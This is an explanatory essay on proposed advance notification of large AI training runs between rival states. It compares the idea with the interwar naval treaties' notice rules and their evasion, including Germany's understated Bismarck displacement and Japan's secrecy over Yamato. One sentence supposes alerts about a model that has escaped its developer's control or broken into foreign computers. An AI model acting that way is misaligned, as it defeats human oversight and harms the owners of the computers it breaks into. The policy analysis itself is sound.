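# Advance notice of large AI training runs, compared with the interwar notices of warship construction

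## What advance notice of a training run would be

Advance notification of AI training runs is a proposed arrangement between states that compete in artificial intelligence. Before a developer under its jurisdiction starts building a large AI model, one government would tell a rival how big the training run will be and when it will begin. The notice could be a single sentence, such as "A training run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP will start at a data center in Texas on 1 March and last roughly three months." The rival would have some weeks or months to ask questions or prepare a response, but would gain no right to veto the run or inspect the site. A government could announce other things in the same way, such as a large order of chips or the abilities a finished model showed in tests.

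By December 2026, no rival AI powers had announced an agreement to give each other advance notice of training runs. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines a pact that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any run above a set size, and would ban undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size. He calls warning a weaker bargain than a cap on what AI may do, since both sides go on developing, but he thinks it useful because it makes surprises less damaging. The pact would appeal to both sides only if each expects the race to continue, doubts that a small lead would harden into a lasting monopoly, and judges that the harm from an emergency scramble to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. If a lead in AI does prove decisive, the leader will have little reason to give the warning that the laggard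 still wants.

### Training runs and compute

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what output the model produces from a given input. A training run is the computation that sets these parameters. Chips repeatedly pass data through the model, measure how far its outputs are from the target, and adjust the parameters slightly. A frontier training run is meant to produce a model at or near the best available at the time.

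Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. "Compute" loosely means both the chips and the computation done on them.

A large training run is hard to conceal because it needs so many chips and so much power. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower rate, a single H100 would need more than 6,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Fifty thousand of them would finish in about 46 days, and the chips alone would draw some 35 megawatts, excluding cooling. Newer chips do more work for the same power, but developers have tended to use such gains for larger runs. The United Nations' *Verification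 of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, estimates that the computing used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, an increase of about a millionfold. According to the brief, monitors can track compute more easily than data or algorithms because it is concentrated in large clusters and data centers.

After the first long run, developers train the working model further, in a stage called post-training. This often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Post-training can change what the model can do while using far less compute than the original run, so an agreement that counted only the original run would miss such changes.

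Lamberth and Scharre pointed out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips working for weeks, while a single use of the finished model, called inference, generally takes much less computing. They concluded that controls on compute are most effective at the training stage, and that a trained model can spread quickly to people who could never have afforded to make it. The difference in computing between training and use is the main technical reason to require notice of training instead of use. That reason has since weakened, because developers now get better answers from some models by letting them compute for longer on each problem. Daley notes that this can add new capabilities without a new training run. He therefore treats a large run as a workable warning sign for now, but only as a proxy for capability, which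 is what worries governments.

### Limits, notices, verification and alerts

A state that has promised only advance notice may train a model of any size, provided that it announces the run beforehand. A limit, by contrast, would prohibit runs above a set size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a limit, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training, measured in FLOP.

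Verification means checking a statement without relying on the word of whoever made it, for example through inspections, satellites, trade records or spies. Lamberth and Scharre cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which relies on inspections, and the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence. A limit or a notice can exist with or without verification. An unverified notice is a declaration, and the recipient must decide how much of it to believe.

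An incident alert comes after something has gone wrong. A government might use one to tell a rival that a model has escaped its developer's control or broken into foreign computers. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to form a channel for such alerts. Lonergan (2026) observes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the channel restrains neither country's AI and has no means of verification. It also does not oblige either government to mention a run that is going to plan, so a country could report every accident promptly and still surprise its rival with a model ten times larger than any before it.

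Actual drafts mix these categories. Article IV of the model treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, includes three of the four. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. Each country must report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international agency before the runs start, and must hand over the training code and an estimate of the total computation. The agency may then monitor the run and ask for copies of the model as it develops. These runs are small by frontier standards. The 50,000 chips in the example above would finish the largest permitted one in about eleven hours.

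The reporting duty in that draft also goes beyond notice, because it makes the report an application for a license. The agency can refuse a run if it does not get enough access to the data. A run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period, and it can order a pause if monitoring finds worrying behavior. Daley's imagined pact has a milder version of this, since it outlaws a large run that nobody has declared or monitored. Plain notice leaves the decision to train entirely with the state that sends it.

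The difference matters politically because people who reject limits may accept talks. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed discussions with Beijing in *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before the American and Chinese presidents met in May 2026. It favored crisis channels and voluntary norms but warned against binding commitments and "verifiable metrics", arguing that an honest party would keep to them while a dishonest one gained an advantage. A duty of notice doesn't fit neatly into either group. It slows nobody down, but it is a formal promise with a number in it, and a government that honors it gives away information that a cheating government would withhold.

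Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measures" for arrangements that inform without restraining. Lonergan describes them as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. The Cold War produced many, and Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, mention hotlines, observers at military exercises and exchanges of data on troop movements. Treaties required some of these, so calling a notice a confidence-building measure does not settle whether it is binding. Their workshop, hosted by OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, also drew up a list of measures suited to large AI models. The list includes crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models and joint testing exercises, but not advance notice of training runs.

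### Who would receive the notice

A developer or a government could address a notice to four quite different recipients, and the choice changes what a rival learns.

If a developer publishes notice of a training run, rival states can read it, but so can commercial competitors, who would like to know when the next model is due. Developers may therefore prefer to publish little or publish late. A confidential report to the developer's own government avoids this problem. California already places duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, but foreign governments learn nothing from a report that the home government keeps confidential.

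An international body could receive the reports from both sides. Under *Article IV*, the agency would keep them confidential and inform the other parties only if it judged that a run had broken the treaty. It would not tell China that an American company was about to start a permitted run, or tell the United States about a Chinese one. Each government would have to treat the agency's silence as reassurance. Daley's version also has a technical secretariat, controlled by both governments, which would receive records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories.

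Notifying the rival state directly is the simplest design on paper and the closest to naval practice. But private companies build most large AI models, as Shoker and colleagues note, so a government would have to learn of a run from the company before it could tell anyone abroad. Navies seldom faced this problem, because an admiralty ordered its own warships and knew their details before anyone else did. A notice to Beijing about a run in Texas could be no more accurate or timely than the company's earlier notice to Washington.

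### The naval precedent

Between the world wars the main naval powers agreed on a series of treaties limiting warships. At the end of the First World War they were heading into a building race that some of them could not afford. Japan was planning eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers, while Britain was nearly bankrupt, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) on the naval-history blog Naval Gazing. In the Washington treaty of 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the ratio 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan and 1.75 each for France and Italy. The treaty also limited aircraft carriers. The London treaty of 1930 extended tonnage limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, though France and Italy did not accept that part. Japan gave notice in December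 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and only the United States, Britain and France signed the second London treaty in 1936. That treaty dropped limits on the total size of fleets but kept limits on individual ships. It also had the parties inform one another of their building programs in advance, according to a later Naval Gazing post (2019). None of the three treaties provided for inspectors.

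Writers on arms control often return to these treaties. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) held them up as a model for dealing with the Soviet navy. Part of their appeal is that rivals agreed to limit capital ships, which Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, calls the ultimate symbols of military power in their day. More of it comes from the kind of weapon they limited. A battleship cost a fortune, took years to build and sat in the open on a slipway during construction. Robert Farley, who teaches security studies at the University of Kentucky, writes in 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race* that the Washington treaty benefited because battleships are "easy to define and hard to hide". The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, could open the 1921 conference by naming particular ships for scrapping. He offered up 30 American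 ships, 15 of them still under construction, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on weapons policy.

Farley was writing about missiles and submarines in East Asia, not about AI, and whether a training run shares either quality is open to dispute. Daley is fairly optimistic that a large run would be hard to hide, because it needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. But the same building full of chips may serve customers one month and train a model the next, so its use is less obvious than that of a slipway with a battleship on it. The R Street Institute says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because no count of a model's parameters tracks what the model can do. That is a serious objection to a limit, which depends on a good unit of measurement, but a weaker objection to a notice. Tonnage was itself a rough guide to how well a ship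 would fight, and a rival could learn from an announcement of 3 × 10^26 FLOP that an unusually large run was coming, even without learning how capable the model would be.

The naval treaties did not provide for inspectors. That makes such agreements look attainable, since governments that would never admit foreign officials to a shipyard still signed them. But the signatories had to rely on one another's figures and on what their own attachés and spies could find out, and Farley notes that Japan exploited the lack of verification to build ships somewhat larger than the rules allowed.

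How much of the naval practice could work for AI therefore depends on whether a state can see and announce a training run as it could a warship under construction, and whether a notice that nobody verifies can reassure a rival who has reason to doubt it.

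## How the naval powers gave notice of new warships

Until 1936, no naval treaty required a government to give its rivals a fixed period of warning before it started building a warship. Earl Stanhope, who presented the second London treaty to the House of Lords, called notice before building "entirely new among treaties of this kind" (Hansard, 1937). The treaties of 1922 and 1930 required the parties to tell one another about new ships, but they required little detail and set no waiting period.

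### Thin notices in 1922 and 1930

The information clause of the Washington treaty covered only capital ships and aircraft carriers that a navy built to replace old ones. A government had to report "promptly" which ships it was replacing, when it authorized each new one, when it laid the keel (the formal start of construction) and when it finished the ship. It also had to give the new ship's length, beam, draft and standard displacement. Standard displacement, the treaties' measure of size, was the weight of a ship ready for sea, with crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The government did not have to report guns, speed or engines. Because "promptly" was the only deadline, a rival might hear of an authorization long before work began or only just before.

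The lack of detail in notices mattered less under that treaty because it also set a building schedule. Its tables listed, year by year, how many capital ships each of the three largest navies could start and which old ones it had to scrap. After a pause of nearly ten years, Britain could lay down two ships in 1931, two in 1932 and one in 1933, none of them above 35,000 tons. Japanese planners could therefore work out the largest lawful British program a decade ahead without any notice from Britain.

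The London treaty of 1930, formally the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended reporting to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Article 10 required a government to report, within one month of laying a keel, the date, the type of ship, its standard displacement, length, beam and draft, and the caliber of its largest gun. The government had to report the same details again within a month of completion. A rival might therefore receive its first official notice of a cruiser four weeks after construction began. Capital ships and carriers stayed under the 1922 rules.

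### From voluntary declarations to a treaty duty

The tonnage limits were due to expire at the end of 1936, and Japan would renew them only if it could have as large a fleet as Britain or the United States. British ministers looked for something less ambitious. According to the United Press Association's *Naval Limitations*, the Marquess of Londonderry told the House of Lords in July 1935 that governments might make voluntary, non-binding declarations of their building programs and change them only after about a year's notice.

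By January 1936 the naval conference in London was considering three plans. Italy proposed that each government declare its program at the start of the financial year, and France wanted a separate notice for each ship. The British plan combined the two and required much more detail about every vessel, according to the United Press Association's *World Navies*. The combined version prevailed, and at the end of the month a committee of the conference adopted a scheme that already had most features of the final rules, including a confidential exchange and a four-month delay, according to British Official Wireless' *Sub-Committee's Report Adopted*.

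President Roosevelt suggested a simpler scheme, a gentleman's agreement among the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Germany. Hull (1936) passed on the suggestion in a telegram of 28 February, *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)*. Each country would tell the others of every decision to lay down a naval vessel over 100 tons, and the group could then invite Japan to join. The decision to build would have triggered the notice, but there was no waiting period and no list of particulars. The United States, Britain and France signed the fuller scheme on 25 March.

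### What Part III required

Part III (Articles 11 to 21) of the second London treaty, formally the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, covers advance notification. The main duties applied to capital ships, aircraft carriers, submarines and "light surface vessels", which included cruisers and destroyers. For minor warships and auxiliaries, governments only had to send lists, updated each January. Craft of 100 tons or less were exempt from both requirements.

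Each government first sent an annual program, which had to reach all the others within the first four months of the calendar year. The program gave the number of ships planned in each category and the caliber of each ship's largest gun. Article 17 barred the government from laying down or acquiring any ship not listed in that program or an earlier one. A government did not have to build everything it listed, so a cautious navy could list a ship it was not sure it wanted. Article 15 reduced the resulting confusion by requiring each government to say, with each new program, which unstarted ships from earlier programs it still meant to build.

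A second notice described each ship individually, and it had to arrive at least four months before the keel-laying. Article 12(b) lists fifteen items, among them:

- standard displacement, length, beam and draft
- designed horsepower and speed
- type of machinery and fuel
- number and caliber of all guns of 3 inches and above
- number of torpedo tubes
- whether the ship could lay mines
- the approximate number of aircraft it would carry

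The list of required details did not include armor, so the builder did not have to say how thick the plates were or where they went. A competent naval architect who knew a battleship's weight, guns and engine power could still estimate how much weight remained for protection.

Under Article 13, a government could not lay a ship's keel until four months after all the other parties had received both its annual program and the ship's particulars. To prevent disputes over slow mail, Article 11 counted information as delivered once the sender had handed it to the recipient's diplomats in the sender's own country. Britain could therefore start the waiting period by giving the papers to the American and French embassies in London.

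Suppose a government's program arrives on 30 April, the last permitted day, and the particulars of one cruiser follow on 1 June. The treaty defines a month as thirty days, so each wait lasts 120 days. The first ends on 28 August and the second on 29 September, the earliest date the government can lay the keel. If it had sent both documents on 1 January, it could have started the ship around the beginning of May.

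Under Article 16, a government that made an important change to a ship's design before laying the keel had to report it and wait at least another four months. If designers gave a cruiser heavier guns and the other parties received the news on 1 September, the keel could not be laid before 30 December. Once the keel was laid, the government had to report important alterations only in the following January, so a change made in February could go unreported for eleven months. The altered ship still had to meet the treaty's limits on size and guns, but within those limits a navy had some room to give notice of one design and finish another.

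After laying the keel, the building country reported the date to the other parties as soon as possible. Within a month of completing the ship, it sent them the same particulars for the finished vessel. They could then compare the finished ship with the one announced, at least on the builder's own figures.

The treaty also covered the obvious ways to acquire a warship without building one. A government that wanted to buy a finished or half-built ship had to declare the purchase with its annual program and wait four months before acquiring it. Article 12(f) required four months' notice of any conversion that would move a completed ship from one category to another or bring an exempt vessel into a notifiable category. When a navy outside the treaty ordered a ship from a yard in a signatory country, Article 18 required that country's government to report the contract date promptly and send the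 particulars as soon as possible, but it did not impose a four-month wait.

An admiralty might not know the details of warships ordered by foreign governments, because it had not placed the orders itself. British law therefore required shipbuilders to get a license from the Admiralty before starting work on a warship and to supply full particulars, as Stanhope explained to the Lords. The 1937 bill also let officials enter a shipyard to get information. Parliament had passed similar acts for the two earlier treaties, so even the naval powers needed domestic reporting before they could keep a promise to notify other governments.

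Recipients had to keep everything confidential until the sender published it. This protected the sender by keeping the information from third countries. But in the Commons debate on the treaty (Hansard, 1937), the Labour member Reginald Fletcher worried that the government would give foreign powers information that it withheld from Parliament.

Several clauses allowed exceptions to the standstill. A government that lost a ship by accident before the end of its normal life could replace it as soon as the others had received the new ship's particulars. A government at war could suspend any of its obligations after notifying the others. Under Articles 25 and 26, a party could depart from its declared program if an outside power built ships beyond the treaty limits, or if some other change affected its security. It first had to explain its reasons and consult the others for three months. After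 that it could build without the four-month delay, though it still had to send the particulars before laying each keel.

A. V. Alexander, who spoke first for the Labour opposition, thought Article 26 was too broad to bind any government determined to evade the treaty. He had a point, since each government judged its own security needs. But the article did rule out the most tempting excuse, which was another party's construction within the treaty's limits. If Britain announced five cruisers within those limits in April, France could not cite them as grounds for exceeding the program it had declared for that year.

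### What the delay was for

Duff Cooper, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the navy), told the Commons that advance notice guarded against two dangers, suspicion and surprise. He argued that a step taken without warning causes far more alarm than the same step announced and fully explained beforehand. The wait between notice and construction gave other governments time to ask for that explanation, but no right to object.

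In Parliament, Geoffrey Mander, a Liberal, hoped the rules would prevent another surprise like the *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made older ones obsolete, or the *Deutschland*, a German warship of the early 1930s that put battleship-sized guns on a much smaller hull. Winston Churchill recalled a scare before the First World War, when people in Britain believed that Germany was secretly building extra battleships in sheds on the Elbe. He had pleaded then for an exchange of information, and the assurances of the German navy's chief, Admiral von Tirpitz, turned out to be true. William Wedgwood Benn remembered the debate of 1909, in which politicians bid against one another over how many battleships to order, using competing estimates of how many other countries had.

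In the Elbe case, rivals overestimated a building program, and accurate figures could have calmed them if they had trusted the numbers. The *Dreadnought*, by contrast, was a real advance, and four months' notice of its guns and speed would have alarmed other navies just as much, but earlier. Notice of such an advance is useful because it gives other navies time to prepare. A navy that learned of a powerful new design in June could redraw its own next ship before laying the keel, or add ships to the following year's program.

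The annual program also replaced tonnage limits to a small extent. Geoffrey Shakespeare, a junior minister at the Admiralty, described it in Hansard as "a form of quantitative limitation for the current year", because each government promised not to exceed what it had announced. He called advance notification the most valuable effect of the treaty and expected it to reduce rumor and panic building. The limit was weak because each government chose its own number and could choose a higher one the next January. The treaty also did not require governments to exchange programs simultaneously, so one that waited until late April could read the others' programs first and plan accordingly.

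### The burden on the leading shipbuilder

*Naval Treaty*, an unsigned article in New Zealand's *Waikato Times*, complained in September 1939 that Part III was an "elaborate network of regulations" that hampered Great Britain, the country with the most highly developed shipbuilding industry. The article added that the treaty as a whole had pushed the powers toward building aircraft, which they could do without telling competitors anything.

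The writer did not explain how the rules hampered Britain, but there are two likely reasons. A uniform delay most hurts the country that could have started soonest, and when all countries exchange designs, the one with the best designers gives away more than it receives. Churchill told the Commons that other nations used to hold back their programs to see what the Admiralty would produce, and that Britain had thrown this lead away. But he was blaming the naval treaties in general, chiefly for their limits on ships and guns, and he said of the exchange of information, "Nothing could be better than that."

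The waiting period probably delayed each British ship by less than 120 days. Article 13 prohibited laying the keel, but nothing in Part III stopped a navy from signing contracts, ordering guns or preparing the slipway in the meantime. The Admiralty was already doing this kind of early work. In July 1936 it announced orders for two battleships so that the contractors could get ready, although it could not lawfully lay the keels until January 1937. A late design change was a bigger problem because it restarted the wait. This was a concern in 1937, when members spent much of the debate on whether Britain's next battleships should carry 16-inch guns instead of 14-inch guns.

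### A late start and a hope for continuation

The signatories had meant the treaty to take effect on 1 January 1937, but only the United States had ratified it by then. France followed in June, and Britain was still passing the necessary law in late July. The *Protocol of Signature* (1936) provided for such a delay by requiring the three governments to report ships promptly after laying them down, with a short list of details much like the one from 1930. That requirement ended on 1 July 1937, so for some weeks neither the protocol nor Part III of the treaty obliged them to report a new ship.

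Britain meanwhile worked to bring in other navies. It signed separate treaties with Germany and the Soviet Union on 17 July 1937, though the Soviet government kept the right to withhold information about its Far Eastern fleet as long as Japan stayed out. Britain was also holding talks with Poland, Turkey and the Nordic countries, and Shakespeare spoke of a general treaty to come.

In an Additional Protocol signed on the same day as the treaty, the signatories expressed the hope that the system of advance notice would continue by international agreement after the treaty expired at the end of 1942. Advance notice was the only rule that the protocol singled out for continuation. This hope was in tension with Article 29, under which none of the treaty's provisions was to be a precedent for any future treaty. Britain renounced the treaty in September 1939, a little over two years after Part III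 took effect.

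## How truthful the naval notices were and whether they reassured

Governments in the late 1930s could trust some naval notices more than others, depending mainly on who had sent them. Germany told Britain that its new battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons, then built a ship of nearly 42,000. Japan refused to tell anyone about the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built. Britain, the United States and France gave one another broadly accurate figures, but they did not expect to fight one another.

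### The *Bismarck*

Germany and the Soviet Union joined the system through separate agreements with Britain in July 1937. Both agreements set limits on individual ships similar to those of the 1936 treaty, as the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, explained in Hansard (1938). The German agreement also required each side to send full details of its building program at least four months before acting on it, according to the judgment of the Nuremberg tribunal, which the French history site PHDN reproduces. The Soviet agreement was looser because, besides the exemption for the Far Eastern fleet, it let the Soviet navy build two capital ships with guns above the 14-inch limit that other navies were then accepting, according to a U.S. State Department telegram of 1937. Both agreements were bilateral, so Germany had to send its figures to Britain but not to the Soviet Union, its main rival in the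 Baltic.

Germany had supplied the *Bismarck*'s figures before this duty existed. In July 1936, the month the keel was laid, German officials told Britain that the ship would displace 35,000 tons, with a beam of 118 feet, a draft of 26 feet and 14.8-inch guns, according to an unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare. The beam was right and the gun size was very nearly right, but the true standard displacement was 41,673 tons, 19 percent more than declared, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons.

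To understate the *Bismarck*'s weight, the Germans also had to understate its draft. A ship sinks until it has displaced its own weight of water, so its reported weight, length, beam and draft have to be consistent. An observer could estimate length and beam from a photograph, but draft is harder to judge because that part of the hull is under water. Germany reported a draft of 25 feet 11 inches, when the true figure at standard displacement was about 28 feet 6 inches. Each foot of draft on a hull that size corresponds to roughly 1,800 tons, so the false draft accounted for around two-thirds of the unreported weight.

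German designers could have reached 35,000 tons only by rearranging the turrets, fitting smaller guns or cutting back the armor. NavWeaps reports that the naval authorities opposed all of these changes and chose to deceive the British and Americans instead. They also expected Japan to reject the 1936 treaty, which would open the way to 45,000-ton ships. They were right, though it took longer than they expected. In June 1938 Germany signed a protocol with Britain that raised the limit to 45,000 tons, which put *Bismarck*'s true size within the limit. Germany still did not correct the figure. A correction would have exposed the earlier lie and used up more of Germany's tonnage, which a 1935 agreement capped at 35 percent of Britain's.

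The Admiralty noticed that the dimensions were odd but drew the wrong conclusion. Its Director of Naval Construction thought such a broad, shallow ship must be meant to fight the Russians in the Baltic, and some senior officers agreed. By early 1937 some members of the Naval Intelligence Division were arguing that the Germans had probably lied. According to Weapons and Warfare, ministers avoided looking closely because they wanted neither a quarrel with Hitler nor the expense of answering him. That account cites no documents, so its view of the ministers' motives deserves some caution. The suspicion is better attested, since the historian Joseph Maiolo titled his article on the Admiralty's technical intelligence *I Believe the Hun is Cheating* (1996). But a public accusation needed solid evidence, which nobody had, according to the naval-history site Navy General Board.

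If the July 1936 notice had given the true figure, the Admiralty would have had it about six months before laying the keels of its next battleships, the *King George V* class. Britain designed these for 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. According to NavWeaps, the British accepted by August 1940 that none of them could defeat the *Bismarck* alone, and planned to send capital ships against it in groups. The false notice was only part of the reason, because Britain had also committed itself to the 14-inch gun for the sake of the treaty, and changing it later would have meant a new design and a long delay.

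Doubts grew when the Germans launched the *Bismarck* in February 1939. British and American naval constructors did not believe the reported draft, and a British diplomat in Hamburg thought the ship sat deeper in the water than it should. By then the false figure had stood for two and a half years. According to Weapons and Warfare, the British learned the ship's full-load displacement only after the war.

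The Nuremberg tribunal found that Germany had falsified the displacement of its capital ships by 20 percent, and recorded that the defense admitted breaking the notice clauses. The breaches may have been worse in submarine construction, where two German historians quoted in the judgment thought that Germany had "adhered the least" to its agreements with Britain.

### Japan's refusal and the higher limit

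Japan broke no treaty by building the *Yamato*. Hoffman, a Marine Corps major, points out in *Naval Arms Control Wins* that Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal and laid the first keel in 1937, after its obligations ended. It also had no duty to announce the ship. According to *Naval Armament Programmes*, in New Zealand's newspaper archive Papers Past, Duff Cooper told the Commons in June 1937 that Britain and Japan would exchange no naval information and that Japan had not told him its plans for battleships.

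Japanese officials argued that the weaker navy needed secrecy more. Japan could not build as many ships as the United States, so it hoped to gain an advantage by building better ones. It would lose much of that advantage if the Americans had time to build similar ships. The navy minister told a secret session of parliament that with freedom of design Japan would not need equal numbers, according to another NavWeaps article, which draws on the historian John Prados. In February 1938 a naval spokesman named Noda told reporters that "countries with smaller resources need greater secrecy" (Evening Star, 1938). He also said that disclosure would restrict Japan's designs, but that silence would give other countries a pretext to expand.

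On 5 February 1938, Britain, France and the United States delivered notes in Tokyo about reports that Japan was building ships beyond the 1936 limits. In its note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), Britain asked for information and assurances by 20 February. Without them, it would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was building such ships or had authorized them. Eden told the Commons on 14 February that Japan had refused two days earlier and had also declined to discuss future limits on tonnage and guns (Hansard, 1938).

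Britain and the United States now wanted the right to build larger ships, but they could not prove that Japan was building them, as Article 25 of the 1936 treaty seemed to require. In London on 1 March, the French representative, who wanted to keep the old limit, said his government had not been able to establish this for certain. According to Moffat's *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs*, Norman Davis, who had chaired the American delegation to the naval conference, thought that the United States could not certify it either and preferred Article 26, the broader clause on national security. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom*, Hull (1938) conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of oversized Japanese ships, but argued that Japan's refusal to give information was itself a threat to American security.

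Britain and the United States still used Article 25, although it was written for known construction. In its formal note, summarized in *Navy Strength* in Papers Past, Britain justified this by citing the reports of large ships and Japan's refusal to give assurances.

Japan had one more chance to settle the matter quietly when its ambassador in London, on his own initiative, asked the Foreign Office what assurances would be enough. Johnson reported the answer in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*. Japan would have to confirm that it had built no ships outside the treaty limits, was building none and did not intend to. It would also have to state the maximum tonnage and gun caliber for each category and give warning of any change. The British were willing to give Japan similar information in return and did not insist on publishing the figures. The 1936 treaty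 required much more of its own members, including particulars of individual ships and a waiting period. But Japan could not have given even these limited assurances truthfully, because the first *Yamato*-class battleship was already under construction.

Britain kept asking through the spring and got nothing, according to the Auckland Star's *Britain's Reply* (1938). On 30 June 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and kept the maximum gun caliber at 16 inches, as Duff Cooper announced in Hansard (1938).

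The new limit was still about 17,000 tons below the displacement of the ship that had prompted it. Warshipsresearch's *Japan intended to launch two battleships in 1941* (2024) lists the *Yamato* class at 62,315 tons, with nine 18.1-inch guns. It compares these figures with an American naval attaché's report of November 1941, which was far too low. The other estimates in the table come from NavWeaps.

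| Date | Who made the estimate | Displacement (tons) | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | American attaché in Tokyo, on Japanese designs | 45,000 to 55,000 | not given |
| Around January 1938 | British, French and German attachés in Tokyo | 45,000 | probably twelve 16-inch |
| November 1941 | American attaché in Tokyo | 40,000 | nine 16-inch |
| October 1942 | U.S. Office of Naval Intelligence | 35,000 | nine 16-inch |
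| February 1944 | American photo interpreters and ship designers | at least 60,000 | nine 18-inch |
| Actual ship | | 62,315 | nine 18.1-inch |

American estimates of the ship's size got worse between 1936 and 1942, even though Japan had by then finished the ship and sent it to sea. Japan contributed to the error by calling the guns "special type 40 cm", or about 16 inches, when their true caliber was 46 cm. A message intercepted in October 1943 contained the false name and strengthened the American belief in 16-inch guns. An aerial photograph taken over the Pacific base at Truk in February 1944 was a breakthrough, but it did not settle the ship's size. The designers who worked out that the ship must weigh at least 60,000 tons then argued that such a ship would be impractical. In August 1944 the Office of Naval Intelligence still printed a figure of 40,000 tons in its weekly bulletin.

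### Exchanges between friendly navies

In the spring of 1938 the American and British governments told each other plainly what they wanted to build, so each could argue about the other's plans without having to guess at them. At the meeting on 1 March Lord Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, asked which types of ship the United States wanted to enlarge and by how much. Hull replied a week later that the United States wanted larger capital ships and did not want to fix an upper limit on their size or guns. Britain wanted a limit below 45,000 tons but accepted that figure as the lowest the powers could agree on.

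Britain then voluntarily gave notice beyond what the treaty required. It told every naval power it had an agreement with that it did not for the present intend to build any capital ship above 40,000 tons, and that it hoped the other European navies would stay below that size too. Its two battleships of the 1938 program would carry 16-inch guns and stay within that limit. The notice addressed a fear France had raised in March, that the first departure from the old limit would upset the naval balance in Europe, where Germany and the Soviet Union had accepted the same limits. A public figure of 40,000 tons gave those navies some reason not to build up to 45,000.

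No one can check how accurate that notice was, because Britain stopped work on the two ships after the war began and never finished them. The *King George V* class provides a partial test. The ships carried the 14-inch guns that Britain had announced, but according to Weapons and Warfare, their displacement grew by about 5,000 tons as the treaty limits lapsed. Friendly navies had also bent the rules in earlier years. Hoffman notes that the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were 3,000 tons over the limit, and that Britain protested at the way the United States modernized its old battleships. He writes that Japan understated the displacement of its new cruisers by up to 3,000 tons. Britain was not planning for a war against the United States, however, so the *Lexington*'s extra weight caused little more than an argument between lawyers and admirals.

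### What a navy could hide

A navy could rarely hide a battleship's existence, but it could misstate the ship's weight, armor and guns for years. In January 1938 the American attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan was building two battleships of well over 35,000 tons and planned a third and possibly a fourth. His count was good, as Japan later started a third ship of the class, the *Shinano*, which it converted into an aircraft carrier. Before the Japanese ships' true size became known, Time magazine remarked that their existence had long been on public record. Germany did not try to hide the *Bismarck* and its sister ship. The Ashburton Guardian's *German Navy* (1937) reported that a German naval yearbook listed two 35,000-ton battleships under construction.

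The reasons are mostly physical. A battleship under construction is hard to hide because it stands in the open on a slipway and thousands of people work on it, some of whom talk. Its weight is harder to judge because it depends on a few feet of hull below the waterline and on the thickness of plates, which an observer can't see from outside. An 18-inch gun also looks much like a 16-inch gun unless a photograph is sharp enough to measure.

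Larger lies were also easier to detect. At Nuremberg, Erich Raeder, the former head of the German navy, discussed two ships that Germany had first planned at 10,000 tons and then enlarged to 26,000. His lawyer asked whether any foreign expert who sighted them at sea would see the difference, and Raeder answered, "Yes, of course," in testimony reproduced on the Battleship Bismarck Website. Nobody could pass off a ship as less than half its real size, but the *Bismarck*'s extra 19 percent was small enough for experts to argue over.

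Observers could also report ships that did not exist. In April 1938 the U.S. Navy Department believed that Japan was building three "supercruisers" of 16,000 to 18,000 tons, with 12-inch guns and a speed of 40 knots, according to *Japs' Powerful Hit-and-run Fleet* in Papers Past. Japan never built them. If Japan had truthfully announced its building program and the Americans had believed it, they would have dropped these ships from their calculations.

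The most valuable details in a naval notice were the hardest for rivals to check. Britain already knew that Germany was building a battleship in Hamburg, but it needed to know the ship's displacement, armor and guns to decide what to build in response. Germany gave a false displacement, and the treaty's list of particulars did not include armor.

### Whether notice calmed anyone

Historians have written much more about the treaties' limits than their notices, so some of their judgments apply to the notices only by extension. Costlow argues that arms control usually records what governments have already decided to do and does little to improve relations between enemies. He quotes the naval historian John Maurer's conclusion that arms control "reflects the larger international environment more than it shapes that environment". The naval notices fit this view well. Britain, the United States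 and France were honest with one another because they had little to fear from one another. Japanese defense policy had treated war with the United States as inevitable since the 1920s, and Japan sent no notices after 1936. Germany sent false ones, and Raeder wrote in 1940 that Hitler had hoped to put off the conflict with Britain until 1944 or 1945.

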